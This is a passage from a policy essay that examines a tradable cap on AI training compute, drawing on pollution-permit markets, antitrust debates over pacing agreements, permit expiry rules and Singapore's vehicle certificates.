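The premise of equal harm is the weakest one for compute. A laboratory that doubles its compute may more than double the danger, because it reaches capabilities that nobody has tested. Suppose the harm, in millions of dollars, equals the square of each laboratory's compute. With 40 units each, the total harm is 40² + 40², or $3.2 billion. After the trade, it is 60² + 20², or $4 billion. The trade creates $400 million of value and $800 million of extra harm, although total compute hasn't changed. The cap also doesn't limit the size of a single training run, so the large laboratory can put all 60 units into one.

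Air pollution has a similar problem, since smoke does more harm when it drifts over a city. Montgomery proposed a separate permit for each place the pollution reaches, which is accurate but requires many markets at once. A compute regulator has simpler options, such as limiting how many permits one company may hold or requiring large users to hold more permits per unit of compute.

| Rule | Large laboratory uses | Small laboratory uses | Value added by trade | Harm |
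|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 40 | 40 | None | $3.2 billion |
| Trade, with a holding limit of 50 | 50 | 30 | $300 million | $3.4 billion |
| Trade, with permits weighted by size | 48.5 | 29.1 | $197 million | $3.2 billion |
| Free trade | 60 | 20 | $400 million | $4 billion |

The holding limit keeps three-quarters of the gain from trade and allows only a quarter of the extra harm. To enforce it, the regulator would have to count a company together with its subsidiaries, partners and contractors, which Iceland doesn't fully do when applying its limit on fishing quota.

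For the weighted permits, the table assumes that a laboratory using q units hands over q²/40 permits, so it needs 40 permits for 40 units but 90 for 60. Because the permits required are proportional to harm, a supply of 80 fixes total harm at $3.2 billion however the laboratories trade. The weighting works only if the regulator knows how harm grows with size. It also gives companies a reason to split into subsidiaries on paper, since two subsidiaries using 30 units each would need 45 permits in total instead of 90. Christoph's risk multipliers depend on a developer's safeguards, so they would account for carelessness but not size.

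A ceiling of 30 units on each training run would still let the large laboratory use 60 by training two models. When harm depends on the size of each run, two runs of 30 and one of 20 do $2.2 billion of harm, less than the two runs of 40 before any trade. When harm depends on how fast a laboratory's research moves overall, the harm stays at $4 billion despite the ceiling. A regulator worried about both dangers would need both a ceiling and a holding limit.

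### The American market in sulphur dioxide

The best-known test of these premises is the market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, which Congress created in 1990 to reduce acid rain. It covered the dirtiest coal-fired power stations from 1995 and nearly all large fossil-fuel ones from 2000. Power companies got most of their permits free, based on how much fuel they had burned in the past. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) reports that less than 3% went to auction each year. Cheating was difficult because monitors in the chimneys recorded emissions continuously.

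Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013) that power stations' SO2 emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while coal-fired generation grew by a quarter. Estimates of the savings from trading range from 15% to 90% of what other policies would have cost. Railway deregulation, rather than the market, caused some of the reduction by making low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheaper for power stations in the Midwest.

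Chan, Chupp and colleagues estimated in *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (2018) that the programme saved about $210 million in 2002 compared with a uniform standard. They also estimated that damage to health was about $2.4 billion higher than if each power station had emitted only what its own permits covered, because trade shifted emissions to places where the pollution reached more people. As with the two laboratories, the harm from trade exceeded the value it created.

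The market later collapsed for a related reason. In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule that would have set a much tighter limit in the eastern states, and the permit price rose above $1,000 a ton. A federal court rejected the rule in 2008, partly because regional trading couldn't guarantee that each state would stop polluting its downwind neighbours. The agency's replacement used new permits and restricted trade between states. By 2012 the old permits sold for less than a dollar. Emissions stayed low under other rules, but the permits companies had saved were nearly worthless. Holders of compute permits would run the same risk if a regulator later found that some users did more harm than others and restricted trade.

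### The price spike in Los Angeles

The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, or RECLAIM, has a more troubled record. It began in 1994 and limited emissions of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, from several hundred factories, refineries and power stations around Los Angeles. In the early years there were more permits than companies needed, so few of them bought equipment to reduce emissions. During California's electricity crisis in 2000, power stations ran far more than usual and needed more permits. The average price rose from about $4,300 a ton in 1999 to about $45,000. In 2001 the regulator took the large power stations out of the market and let them pay a fee of about $15,000 for each ton they emitted above their allocation.

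Scarcity may not explain the whole rise. According to Montero, Kolstad and Wolak found that electricity generators used high permit prices to justify higher bids in the electricity market. A generator could do this without being a large buyer of permits, as long as permit prices varied widely between deals and a regulator might later ask it to justify its costs. Montero suggests that generators in a hurry may also have had little bargaining power, though he admits that this doesn't fully fit the findings.

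Demand for compute permits could jump in the same way if one developer announced a breakthrough and its rivals rushed to copy it. The regulator would then face great pressure to issue more permits or let companies pay a fee, as the Los Angeles regulator did.

Evidence from RECLAIM did support the independence property. The program randomly assigned companies to one of two permit cycles, so similar companies received different allocations. Meredith Fowlie and Jeffrey Perloff used these differences in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs* (2013) and found no sign that a larger allocation led to higher emissions. But RECLAIM had hundreds of participants, and there are only a handful of frontier AI developers.

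Critics also feared that trade would concentrate pollution in poor neighbourhoods. In *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?* (2012), Fowlie, Stephen Holland and Erin Mansur compared RECLAIM's facilities with similar ones elsewhere in California. Emissions fell about 20% more under RECLAIM, and the change didn't differ significantly with the income or race of the people nearby. Corbett Grainger and Thanicha Ruangmas later tracked where the wind carried the pollution and found that richer areas benefited more. The equivalent risk with compute is that trade would concentrate it in one company, because the harm from a dangerous model isn't limited to the area around the data centre.

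### A market with few buyers

Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, models a permit market in which one firm is large enough to move the price and many small firms take the price as given. The large firm has a reason to manipulate the price unless its first allocation equals the number of permits it would use in a competitive market. If it starts with fewer, it buys too few to keep the price down, and if it starts with more, it sells too few to keep the price up.

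To apply this to the earlier example, replace the small laboratory with many small companies that together value compute in the same way.

| Permits the large laboratory gets first | Units it ends up using | Permit price |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 53 | $33 million |
| 60 | 60 | $40 million |
| 80 | 67 | $47 million |

The independence property now fails, because the first allocation affects final use. From an equal split, trade adds $356 million in value instead of $400 million. A regulator worried about large laboratories might not mind this outcome, since the large laboratory ends up with 53 units instead of 60. But if the large laboratory receives all the permits, it keeps more compute than it would in a competitive market and charges the small companies more for the permits it sells.

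A few companies can hold a large share of permits without manipulating the market. Four companies received 43% of the sulphur dioxide permits for 1995 to 1999, but the two studies that Montero reviews found no sign of market power. Total emissions roughly followed the path expected in a competitive market. The four companies later bought many permits but also sold some, which a buyer trying to hold down the price wouldn't do. Montero cautions that neither study compared permit prices with the companies' marginal costs, which would be the formal test. The four could also trade with many other power companies, whereas a frontier developer might find only two or three others that needed permits on the same scale.

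The theory is less reliable for a market of that kind. Montero gives an example with two large firms and a negligible number of small ones, where a standard model predicts almost no trade and costs twice as high as if the firms had bargained. He finds this prediction unreasonable, but other models also have weaknesses, and some allow several outcomes. Trade hardly happened in at least one real market. In the early 1980s Wisconsin allowed companies and towns to trade rights to pollute the Fox River, and despite large expected gains, only one trade is on record.

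A large developer could also buy permits to hold back its competitors. Suppose the market is otherwise competitive, but each permit its small competitors lack brings the large laboratory another $10 million from customers the small companies would have won. The laboratory would then end up with 65 units instead of 60, and the small companies would have 15 instead of 20. Montero doubts that this tactic usually changes trade much. In his numerical example, other effects cancel it out, though he says the result depends on the market.

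If companies can save permits for later, a large seller has much more power over the price than a large buyer. A large buyer struggles to push the price down because small holders know it will rise later and refuse to sell cheaply now. In a simulation that Montero reports, a large buyer lowered the initial price by about 4% and added 7% to total costs, while a large seller raised the price by 55% and added 28%. A regulator that expects companies to save permits should therefore worry more about giving the largest developers too many than too few.

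### Auctions, past use, benchmarks and reserves

The distribution method determines who receives the value of the permits. At $40 million each, the 80 permits in the example are worth $3.2 billion. Without a cap, and ignoring the cost of chips, the two laboratories would use 100 and 60 units. The table compares distribution methods in a competitive market where recipients may sell their permits, so the laboratories end up with 60 and 20 units in every row.

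| Method | Large laboratory gets free | Small laboratory gets free | Who receives the $3.2 billion | What companies have reason to do beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 0 | 0 | The government | Nothing to raise their allocation |
| Past use | 50 | 30 | Existing users, especially the largest | Train more |
| Reversed past use | 30 | 50 | Existing users, especially smaller ones | Train less |
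| Benchmark | Depends on efficiency | Depends on efficiency | Efficient companies | Save compute, but produce more |
| 10% reserve, the rest by past use | 45 | 27 | Existing users, and $320 million to newcomers and universities | Train more, or set up companies that qualify as new |

Governments have usually allocated permits based on past use. Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, list examples that include carbon permits, catch shares and New York taxi licences. This method wins support from existing users, but it can also encourage extra use before the rules start, because more use earns more permits. Suppose a unit of training costs $10 million in 2027, and each unit used that year earns half a permit a year for the next five years. If permits are expected to sell for $8 million each, the 2.5 permits earned by each unit would be worth $20 million, so a developer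 could profit even from training that had no other value.

In a simulation of 4,898 fishing firms on the high seas, Costello and Grainger found that firms expecting permits based on past catches would leave fewer fish in the sea than if no market were planned. They point out that the European Union announced its carbon market in 2001 and based free permits on emissions from 2001 to 2004, which may have encouraged companies to emit more in those years.

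A government can try to prevent this by using a base year from before it announced the scheme. Costello and Grainger doubt this still works, because companies now expect such markets and regulators may have no measurements from earlier years. AI developers at least have billing records and logs. But training compute has grown so quickly that a base year before the current debate would leave out some newer developers and give others permits for far less compute than they now use.

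Costello and Grainger prefer "reverse-grandfathering", which gives more permits to companies that used less before the market opened. In the table, each laboratory starts with 80 permits and loses half a permit for every unit it used earlier. If neither changes its behaviour, the large laboratory gets 30 permits and the small one gets 50, so both have a reason to use less compute before the market opens. But a company that had never trained a model would qualify for 80 permits, so the government would need strict rules on who counts as a developer.

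This method would also counter the rush to train models before the cap begins. Developers would hurry to beat any cap with a known start date, even if the government planned to auction every permit, because a model finished the day before needs no permits and remains useful for months or years.

Auctions raise public money, which Christoph would spend on auditors, testing facilities and other safety work in countries that lack them. However, a large bidder can manipulate an ordinary auction in which everyone pays the same price. If all bidders are honest, the large laboratory buys 60 permits for $2.4 billion. If it stays away instead, the small companies buy all 80. They have no use for the last 20, so the laboratory can then buy 40 from them at $20 million each. It gets less compute, but after paying for the permits it is $600 million better off.

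Montero has proposed refunding part of the price, so that each bidder ends up paying only what its permits would have been worth to the others. In the example, the large laboratory would get 60 permits for $800 million, so it would have no reason to stay away or bid less than the permits are worth to it. In a simulation of five polluters on a Chilean river, the method reduced total compliance costs, including payments for permits, to $6.2 million a year, from $11.7 million under uniform limits. The rebates ranged from $38 for the smallest polluter to almost $578,000 for a pulp and paper mill. A government would find it hard to justify a $1.6 billion rebate to the largest AI developer.

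Under a benchmark, the regulator gives companies permits for each unit of output, based on how many an efficient company would need to produce it. That works reasonably well for steel, where the output is a tonne of metal, but training has no comparable output. Bornstein and Bedi's formula for inference counts FLOP, so a company earns a larger allowance by using more compute. If the regulator counted models instead, companies would train many small ones. If it used test scores, it would reward the capability growth that the cap is meant to slow.

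Reserving permits for universities and new companies raises the simpler problem of whether to let them sell. If a university may sell its 8 permits, it can earn $320 million, but a frontier developer may end up with the compute, and the reserve then works as a research grant. If the university may not sell, it keeps the compute as long as it can get chips. The two laboratories then split the remaining 72 units 56 to 16, and the permit price rises to $44 million. A sensible compromise would let newcomers and universities sell only to each other.

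### The charge that pacing creates a cartel

A cartel limits what its members produce and divides the total among them. A cap with free permits for existing developers would do much the same by law, so critics could raise the same objection to it that they have raised to calls for slower AI development. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety as a pretext for a cartel, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

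Developers would not necessarily profit from a cap. In the two-laboratory example, their compute is worth $6.8 billion to them without a cap and $5.2 billion with one, even if they get every permit free. They could gain if scarcity let them charge their customers more, or if a slowdown let them spend less on racing each other. The American Conservative makes the second argument, saying that frontier developers are losing money on training and expansion and that a slowdown would let them cut that spending without fear that a rival would overtake them.

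The magazine compares pacing with the railway cartels, which lobbied for published rates so that no member could secretly undercut the others. A public register of compute permits would similarly show each developer whether its rivals were holding back. Both a regulator enforcing a cap and a cartel would need that information, so the register alone doesn't show the purpose of a scheme. The method of allocation is better evidence of that purpose. If the government auctions the permits, existing developers have to pay for the scarcity that the cap creates.

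Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is suspicious of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption from antitrust law. He said they wanted barriers to entry to protect their position, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

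In August 2026, a month before these criticisms, Amodei had said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed to rules Anthropic had supported that exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget (Fortune, 2026). A permit scheme could easily exempt small users too. This would help a startup but not a medium-sized developer, which would need to buy permits just as it began to challenge the leaders.

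Developers would find it hard to design a private agreement that avoids the antitrust risk. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the features that make such an agreement work also make it easier to attack in court. Firm commitments, ways for companies to check on each other and penalties for breaking the deal all help to prove that competitors have agreed to restrict output. A permit market run by the developers themselves would have all these features and a fixed total divided into shares.

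Safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would endanger the public. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to frontier AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. But a company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

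On 18 September 2026, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). They claim that the companies agreed to slow development, making their subscriptions less valuable. Most of the alleged coordination consists of public statements on the day Amodei published his first essay on pacing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Public agreement with an essay is much weaker evidence of coordination than a contract with quotas and penalties would be.

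The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Their argument therefore doesn't apply to a cap imposed by Congress. Felstead likewise says the antitrust problem would largely disappear if a statute required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. The same reasoning should cover a statutory limit on compute.

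Some lawyers think even private cooperation is less legally risky than this suggests. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as part of a wider legitimate collaboration. Clubic also describes a European case in which carmakers collaborated on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and paid about $1 billion in fines. The case shows that regulators can punish an agreement to be less safe without banning cooperation on safety.

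Few American antitrust officials support a special exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former heads of the FTC and the antitrust division think existing law leaves room for legitimate safety work. In 2014 the two agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, and similar guidance could cover dangerous flaws in AI models. An agreement on training investment or the pace of development is much closer to what antitrust law prohibits. Most experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also rejected an exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful.

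A permit market created by statute would still need antitrust enforcement. The law would protect a developer that bought permits in the ordinary way, but it should not protect two developers that agreed not to bid against each other, or one that paid a rival to sell its permits and stop training. Even honest trading could reveal a developer's plans, since competitors that saw it suddenly buy 50 permits would infer that a large training run was coming. The regulator could hide buyers' names until the run was over, but it would then have to watch for collusion itself.

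## Permits that expire

A government that has distributed permits must also decide how long they last. A use-by date, a term and a forfeiture rule all put a time limit on a permit, but they serve different purposes.

A use-by date is the last day on which a permit covers training. A permit for 2028 would be worthless on 1 January 2029, although its holder might receive a new one that day. The date stops holders from stockpiling permits, which keeps each year's training close to that year's cap.

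A fixed term limits how long a developer has the right to receive permits. A developer might hold 2% of the cap for five years, after which the government would auction that share again and newcomers could bid for it. If the government staggered the terms so that a fifth of all shares ended each year, 200 units of a 1,000-unit cap would come up for auction annually. Fixed terms also let the government change the rules without buying back rights, which Australia had to do with water. The government can lower the cap without fixed terms, since each percentage share would then yield fewer permits.

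Under a forfeiture rule, a holder loses the permits it doesn't use. For example, if a developer uses only 60 of its 100 units two years in a row, the government cuts its future allocation to 60. This stops a company from holding unused permits just to keep them from rivals, but it also gives the developer a reason to spend its 40 spare units on pointless training. A limit on how many permits each company may hold deals with hoarding without giving companies a reason to waste compute.

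### Saving and borrowing

Banking unused permits for later weakens a use-by date. Borrowing is the reverse: a holder uses a later period's permits now.

Suppose a laboratory receives 100 units a year and saves 25 a year for four years.

| Year | Units received | Units used | Units saved by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 2 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 3 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 4 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
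| 5 | 100 | 200 | 0 |

Over five years the laboratory uses 500 units, the same as it would have used without saving. But in the fifth year it can put 200 units into a single training run. If four laboratories did the same, they would use 800 units that year under an unchanged yearly cap of 400.

Whether permits expire matters less in a carbon market, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage whether a company emits it this year or in four years. A unit of compute achieves more if it is used later, because training methods improve. If they improve threefold a year, a unit saved in the first year and used in the fifth achieves 81 times as much. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to save, though one that held back a quarter of its compute for four years would risk falling behind its rivals.

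Borrowing appeals most to a developer in a hurry. A developer with permits for 100 units a year could borrow 50 from next year, use 150 now and have 50 left for next year. If it then went bankrupt, or persuaded the government to forgive the debt, total training would exceed the cap. Borrowing would also bring the largest runs forward, which defeats the purpose of a cap meant to gain time.

A ban on both saving and borrowing wouldn't limit the size of a training run. A run that starts in July 2028 and ends in June 2029 can use 100 units from each year's allocation, or 200 in all. A regulator worried about very large models would need a separate ceiling on each run.

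### Europe's permits for 2005–07

The European Union used expiring permits in the first phase of its carbon market, a trial that ran from 2005 to 2007. Under *Article 13 Validity of allowances*, permits covered emissions only in the period for which governments had issued them. Governments cancelled unused permits soon after the next period began. According to the text reproduced by Freie Universität Berlin, they could give holders new permits in exchange but didn't have to.

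The Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, explains that the EU had no record of past emissions when its permit scheme started. Nobody could tell whether a company with spare permits had cut its pollution or had simply received too many.

*The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective* (Ellerman and Joskow, 2008) describes how prices diverged between first-phase and second-phase permits, which each covered a tonne of the same gas and differed only in their dates. In April 2006, several governments reported that companies had emitted much less in 2005 than traders had expected. Within a week, the price of first-phase permits halved, from over €30 to about €15. Contracts for second-phase permits fell by a third, to about €20. The first-phase price then fell from above €15 in September 2006 to zero in March 2007, while the second-phase price stayed near €20.

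A closed period almost always ends with too many permits or too few. Suppose 1,000 compute permits expire on 31 December and developers need only 980. Everyone with a spare permit tries to sell it before it becomes worthless, so the price falls towards zero. If developers need 1,020, the price jumps to the fine. A small error in the forecast can therefore move the price from almost nothing to the full fine, or the reverse.

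Alberola and Chevallier (2007) argue in *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions* that the ban on saving permits helps explain the low price, alongside the oversupply. The gap between the two prices supports their argument, since a first-phase permit would have kept much of its value if companies could have used it in 2008. But the ban also stopped companies from carrying the surplus into the second phase, which would have loosened that phase's cap.

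Ellerman and Joskow point out that companies with spare permits had no duty to sell, and many stayed out of the market, so prices were high in 2005 despite the surplus. Missing information added to the trouble, because almost half the trial had passed before anyone saw reliable figures. A compute regulator could avoid that delay by publishing total use every month, but universities and small companies with spare permits might be just as slow to sell.

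EU permits issued since 2013, by contrast, are valid indefinitely under the amended *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003). By the start of 2013, companies had built up a surplus of 2.1 billion permits, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2015). *The economics of the EU ETS market stability reserve* reports that the number of permits issued each year had exceeded emissions since 2009. The price stayed above zero only because traders expected permits to become scarce eventually. Letting companies save permits prevented another price collapse, but it left them with a huge stock to use later.

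### How institutions have rationed computing time

Universities and companies have faced smaller versions of these problems when sharing time on their own computers. In 1968 Ivan Sutherland described an auction, which he called a futures market, for time on a computer at Harvard. Users bid in an artificial currency, and more important projects received more of it. The price of an hour rose and fell with demand.

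In Sutherland's auction, users got their currency back once their reserved time ended. They had no monthly budget to use up before it lapsed, so the auction avoided the monthly swings in use that other schemes produced. Annual compute permits with a strict use-by date could likewise cause a rush to use them every December. The closest equivalent to Sutherland's currency would be a limit on how much computing power a developer may use at any one moment. A developer that used less than its limit in March could not carry the difference over to April.

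Google later ran auctions in which its engineering teams traded quotas, which were long-term rights to use processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters of machines. Google gave the teams "budget dollars" to spend and also sold resources itself. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes the auctions.

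Each team listed the bundles it would accept and the most it would pay, or the least it would take if it was selling. A computer program set a starting price for each resource and added up what the teams wanted at those prices. If they wanted more of a resource than was available, the program raised that resource's price and added up demand again, until nothing was short. Every successful buyer of a resource paid the same price per unit. A team got a complete bundle or nothing. That rule would suit compute permits, because a training run is hard to shrink.

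Google set starting prices above cost in crowded clusters and at or below cost in underused ones. The plan worked in the early results, with most buyers bidding for space in underused clusters and most sellers offering space in crowded ones. Some large teams sold their quotas in expensive clusters and moved, while others paid a large premium to stay because moving would have meant rebuilding their software.

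Teams also learned to bid closer to the final price, with the typical gap for winning bids falling from 0.92% to 0.09% over the last three of six auctions. However, only half the proposed trades went through in the last auction. Some teams began to profit from price differences between auctions, and Google responded by redesigning its budgeting to discourage teams from hoarding resources or exaggerating their needs. Stokely and colleagues call these results preliminary and had no comparison group of teams without a market.

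Markets of this kind have not spread widely in research computing. In *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (2005), Shneidman, Ng and colleagues noted that projects to create them reappeared every few years without catching on. AuYoung, Chun and colleagues ran two such markets, one for PlanetLab, a network of computers shared by researchers, and one for a large set of sensors (*Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation*, 2007). Some users couldn't accept the uncertainty of an auction, so the researchers let them pay extra to get resources immediately. They also taxed savings, which limited how much buying power users could build up by waiting.

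Public research systems usually award computing time to a project for a limited period. In the United States, the National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme gives researchers credits, which they exchange for time on particular machines. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which runs European supercomputers, awards time on a specific machine. Researchers generally lose unused credits or time when the award ends, unless they get an extension, and they can't sell them to another project. ACCESS lets researchers move between machines, but at official exchange rates rather than market prices.

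All of these schemes divide machines that an institution already has or controls. A high price in Google's auctions was a signal to add machines, whereas a high price under a cap wouldn't create more permits. The schemes are useful evidence about how people bid, save and hoard, but they can't show how an industry would respond to a limit on its total compute.

### A rule for unused compute permits

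A compute regulator needs a rule that prevents both the price collapse of 2007 and the laboratory's 200-unit run. A compromise that lets permits last one extra year would not prevent the run, because the laboratory would use its oldest permits first. By the fifth year it would have used the permits from the first three years and would still have 100 from the fourth and 100 from the fifth.

A better rule would reduce the value of saved permits each year, much like the savings tax. If methods improve threefold each year, a third of a permit next year achieves as much as a whole permit does now, so the regulator could cancel two-thirds of all saved permits at the end of each year. The table shows what the laboratory could use in the fifth year under this rule if it again used 75 units in each of the first four.

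| Rule on saving | Units available in the fifth year |
|---|---|
| No limit | 200 |
| Permits last one extra year | 200 |
| Saved permits lose two-thirds of their value each year | 112 |
| At most 10 permits carried into the next year | 110 |
| No saving | 100 |

The last three rules all prevent a large build-up of saved permits, but the discount also puts a floor under the price. If traders expect permits to cost $12 million next year, a spare permit is worth about $4 million in December, because a third of it carries over. With a limit of 10 saved permits per developer, the price could still collapse if most developers had more than 10 to spare.

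The discount depends on an uncertain estimate of how fast methods improve. But an error would affect only the saved permits, and the regulator could correct it at the next annual review. The discount looks like the best choice when combined with a ban on borrowing and a ceiling on individual runs, though no government has tested this combination.

### Singapore's expiring right to a car

Singapore attaches an expiring right to a durable machine, whereas the earlier examples concern rights to emit or compute within a period. Anyone who wants to register a vehicle in Singapore must first win a Certificate of Entitlement, which allows the vehicle to be used for ten years. The government introduced the system in 1990, when the number of cars had been growing by as much as 12% a year, according to DollarsAndSense's *History Of The COE, And How It Has Evolved Since 1990*.

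The Land Transport Authority sets quotas every three months for smaller cars, larger cars, commercial vehicles and motorcycles. An open category covers any vehicle except motorcycles. The authority holds auctions twice a month. All successful bidders in a category pay the same price, and bidders can raise their bids before the auction closes.

The winner then has one to six months to register a vehicle, depending on the category. If the winner misses that deadline, the certificate lapses, and the authority keeps the deposit and can reissue the certificate. The Straits Times' *12.9% more COEs available from Nov to Jan* (2023) reports that 267 motorcycle certificates expired unused between July and September 2023 and went back into the next quota. Singapore thus combines a deadline for use, a ten-year term and forfeiture. If a compute regulator also reissued unused permits, a charity that bought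 50 and left them idle would only delay 50 units of training.

After ten years, the owner either deregisters the vehicle or renews the certificate. Renewing requires no bid, and the owner pays the average auction price of the previous three months, which protects against an unusual price on a single day. An owner who deregisters a vehicle before its certificate expires may get a rebate for the unused time. If the certificate cost S$120,000 and had three years left, a proportional rebate would be S$36,000.

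In Singapore, deregistered vehicles make room for new ones. Each quarterly quota includes 25% of the certificates freed by deregistrations over the previous year, so 60,000 deregistrations would add 15,000 certificates to the next quota. The quota for November 2026 to January 2027 is 19,298, according to CNA's *COE quota for November to January increases by more than 1%* (2026). That is about 2% of the 963,391 vehicles in the country at the end of 2025, a figure from the Land Transport Authority's *Monthly COE Quota for May 2026 to July 2026* (2026).

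Only commercial vehicles have a growth allowance, which is 0.25% a year (The Business Times, *COE quota*, 2026). But the authority can still raise the total. In 2024 it announced up to 20,000 extra certificates over several years in connection with a new road-pricing system (CNA, *COE quota to fall for February to April period*, 2026).

Because the supply of new certificates depends on past deregistrations, a year of heavy car buying leads to a surge in new certificates ten years later, when the old ones expire together. Since May 2023 the authority has smoothed these peaks with a method it calls "cut and fill". Some owners renew for only five years and can't renew again, so the authority knows when their vehicles must leave the road. It offers those certificates to new buyers early and doesn't reissue them when the old vehicles go. This borrowing from future supply is fairly safe because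 the owners must deregister.

Singapore restricts trade much more tightly than most permit schemes. Certificates were transferable at first, but the government ended this in 1991 after speculators began buying them for resale, DollarsAndSense reports. Today, winning bidders can't transfer car or motorcycle certificates. Individuals who win a commercial or open certificate can transfer it once, but companies can't transfer one at all. Once a vehicle is registered, its certificate stays with it, so people can still trade the remaining time by selling the vehicle.

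Certificate prices have varied widely. One early certificate cost S$3,500, according to Roots' *Certificate of entitlement (under the Vehicle quota system)*, a government heritage page. The Straits Times' *The COE Story* (2016) describes a long decline in prices after the government acted against speculation and restricted car loans in 1995.

In November 2008, during the financial crisis, the price of a certificate for smaller cars fell from S$10,455 to S$2 in two weeks. According to the trade magazine Torque, there were 1,852 bids for 1,851 certificates, and the lowest successful bid set the price for everyone. By December 2010 an open certificate cost S$64,900, after news of a smaller quota set off panic bidding. The price of a certificate for larger cars reached S$96,210 in January 2013, according to Motorist's *What Went On The Last Time COE Prices Were At Record Highs?*. It reached S$150,001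 in late 2023, according to The Straits Times' *LTA to further raise COE supply for next 3 months* (2023).

The permit price for smaller cars reached its own record of S$139,001 on 4 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Cat A COE premium hits all-time high of $139,001* (2026) reports that officials attributed this to strong demand for mass-market electric cars and a recent car show. A dealer thought buyers were also hurrying because the government was reviewing the system. Two weeks later the price had fallen to S$130,100, still above the S$125,600 for larger cars, according to The Straits Times' *Cat A COE price falls to $130,100* (2026).

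Officials had divided the two categories by engine size and power, and many popular electric cars fell into the cheaper category until demand made it the more expensive one. The government now proposes to merge the categories and add surcharges of up to S$15,000 for expensive cars, with rebates for cheap ones. A compute regulator that sold separate permits for small and large training runs would have to expect similar shifts as training methods changed.

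### A three-year permit for a five-year chip

The closest equivalent for AI would be a permit to own and run one chip. Suppose each permit lasts three years and costs $2,000 a year, paid in advance for the whole term. The chip costs $30,000, remains useful for at least five years, and earns $9,000 a year after electricity and other running costs.

Without the right to renew the permit, the owner earns $27,000 in three years but spends $36,000. The purchase makes sense only if the chip then resells for more than $9,000. With a two-year renewal at the same annual price, the owner earns $45,000 in total and spends $40,000, for a profit of $5,000.

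Even with guaranteed renewal, the owner can lose money if the permit price rises. At $6,000 a year, two more years cost $12,000. The owner will still renew, because the chip earns $18,000 in that time, but will lose $3,000 on the whole investment. A permit that lasts as long as the chip's useful life would avoid this, but the government would have to wait longer to change the rules.

Singapore can retire a car by ending its certificate, since the car can't then be driven on the road. Ending a training permit has a much weaker effect on a chip, because the owner can still use it for inference or sell it to someone in a country without permits. To get a similar result, a regulator would need a permit that covers every use of the chip and a way to enforce it, such as chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed.

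The larger difference is that a new chip can do more work than the one it replaces. A new car takes up about as much road as the old one, so Singapore can issue one certificate for each vehicle that leaves. But if the owners of 10,000 A100s replaced them with H100s and the regulator reissued 10,000 permits, the new chips could do the work of about 32,000 A100s. To keep capacity constant, the regulator would have to count FLOP/s instead of chips and issue permits for only about 3,100 H100s.

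Counting chips would also change who renews. A permit covers much more computation on an H100 than on an A100, so the H100's owner could usually afford to pay more for it. As faster chips arrived, the price of permits would rise and more owners of older chips would decide not to renew. A government that counted chips might therefore drive old hardware out of training without requiring anyone to retire it, while total training compute continued to grow.

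## Retiring older chips as a condition of a permit

An AI chip outlasts its training permit, so a government that wants fewer or different chips would have to make owners give up the ones they have. It could do this through a retirement condition, under which a company receives a permit or a new chip only after taking older hardware out of use.

No known published proposal makes retiring older chips a condition of a tradable compute permit. The closest ideas are in Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development together. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes the plan's tradable permits to build compute, which limit how much companies may add but don't require anyone to scrap existing chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains the plan's fallback for consumer hardware. If factories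 were on course to make about twice as many consumer chips as today, governments could redesign those chips so that they can't train AI, cap the number without the redesign, and let companies trade under that cap. This would give manufacturers a reason to switch designs, but people could keep their old chips.

The case for a retirement condition therefore rests on arithmetic, economic theory and the record of other industries.

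### What counts as retirement

An owner can stop using a chip for training in several ways, and some of them leave the world's training capacity where it was.

| What the owner does with the chip | Can the owner still train on it? | Can anyone else? | How easily can someone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys it | No | No | Not at all |
| Disables it permanently | No | Only by defeating the lock | Depends on the lock |
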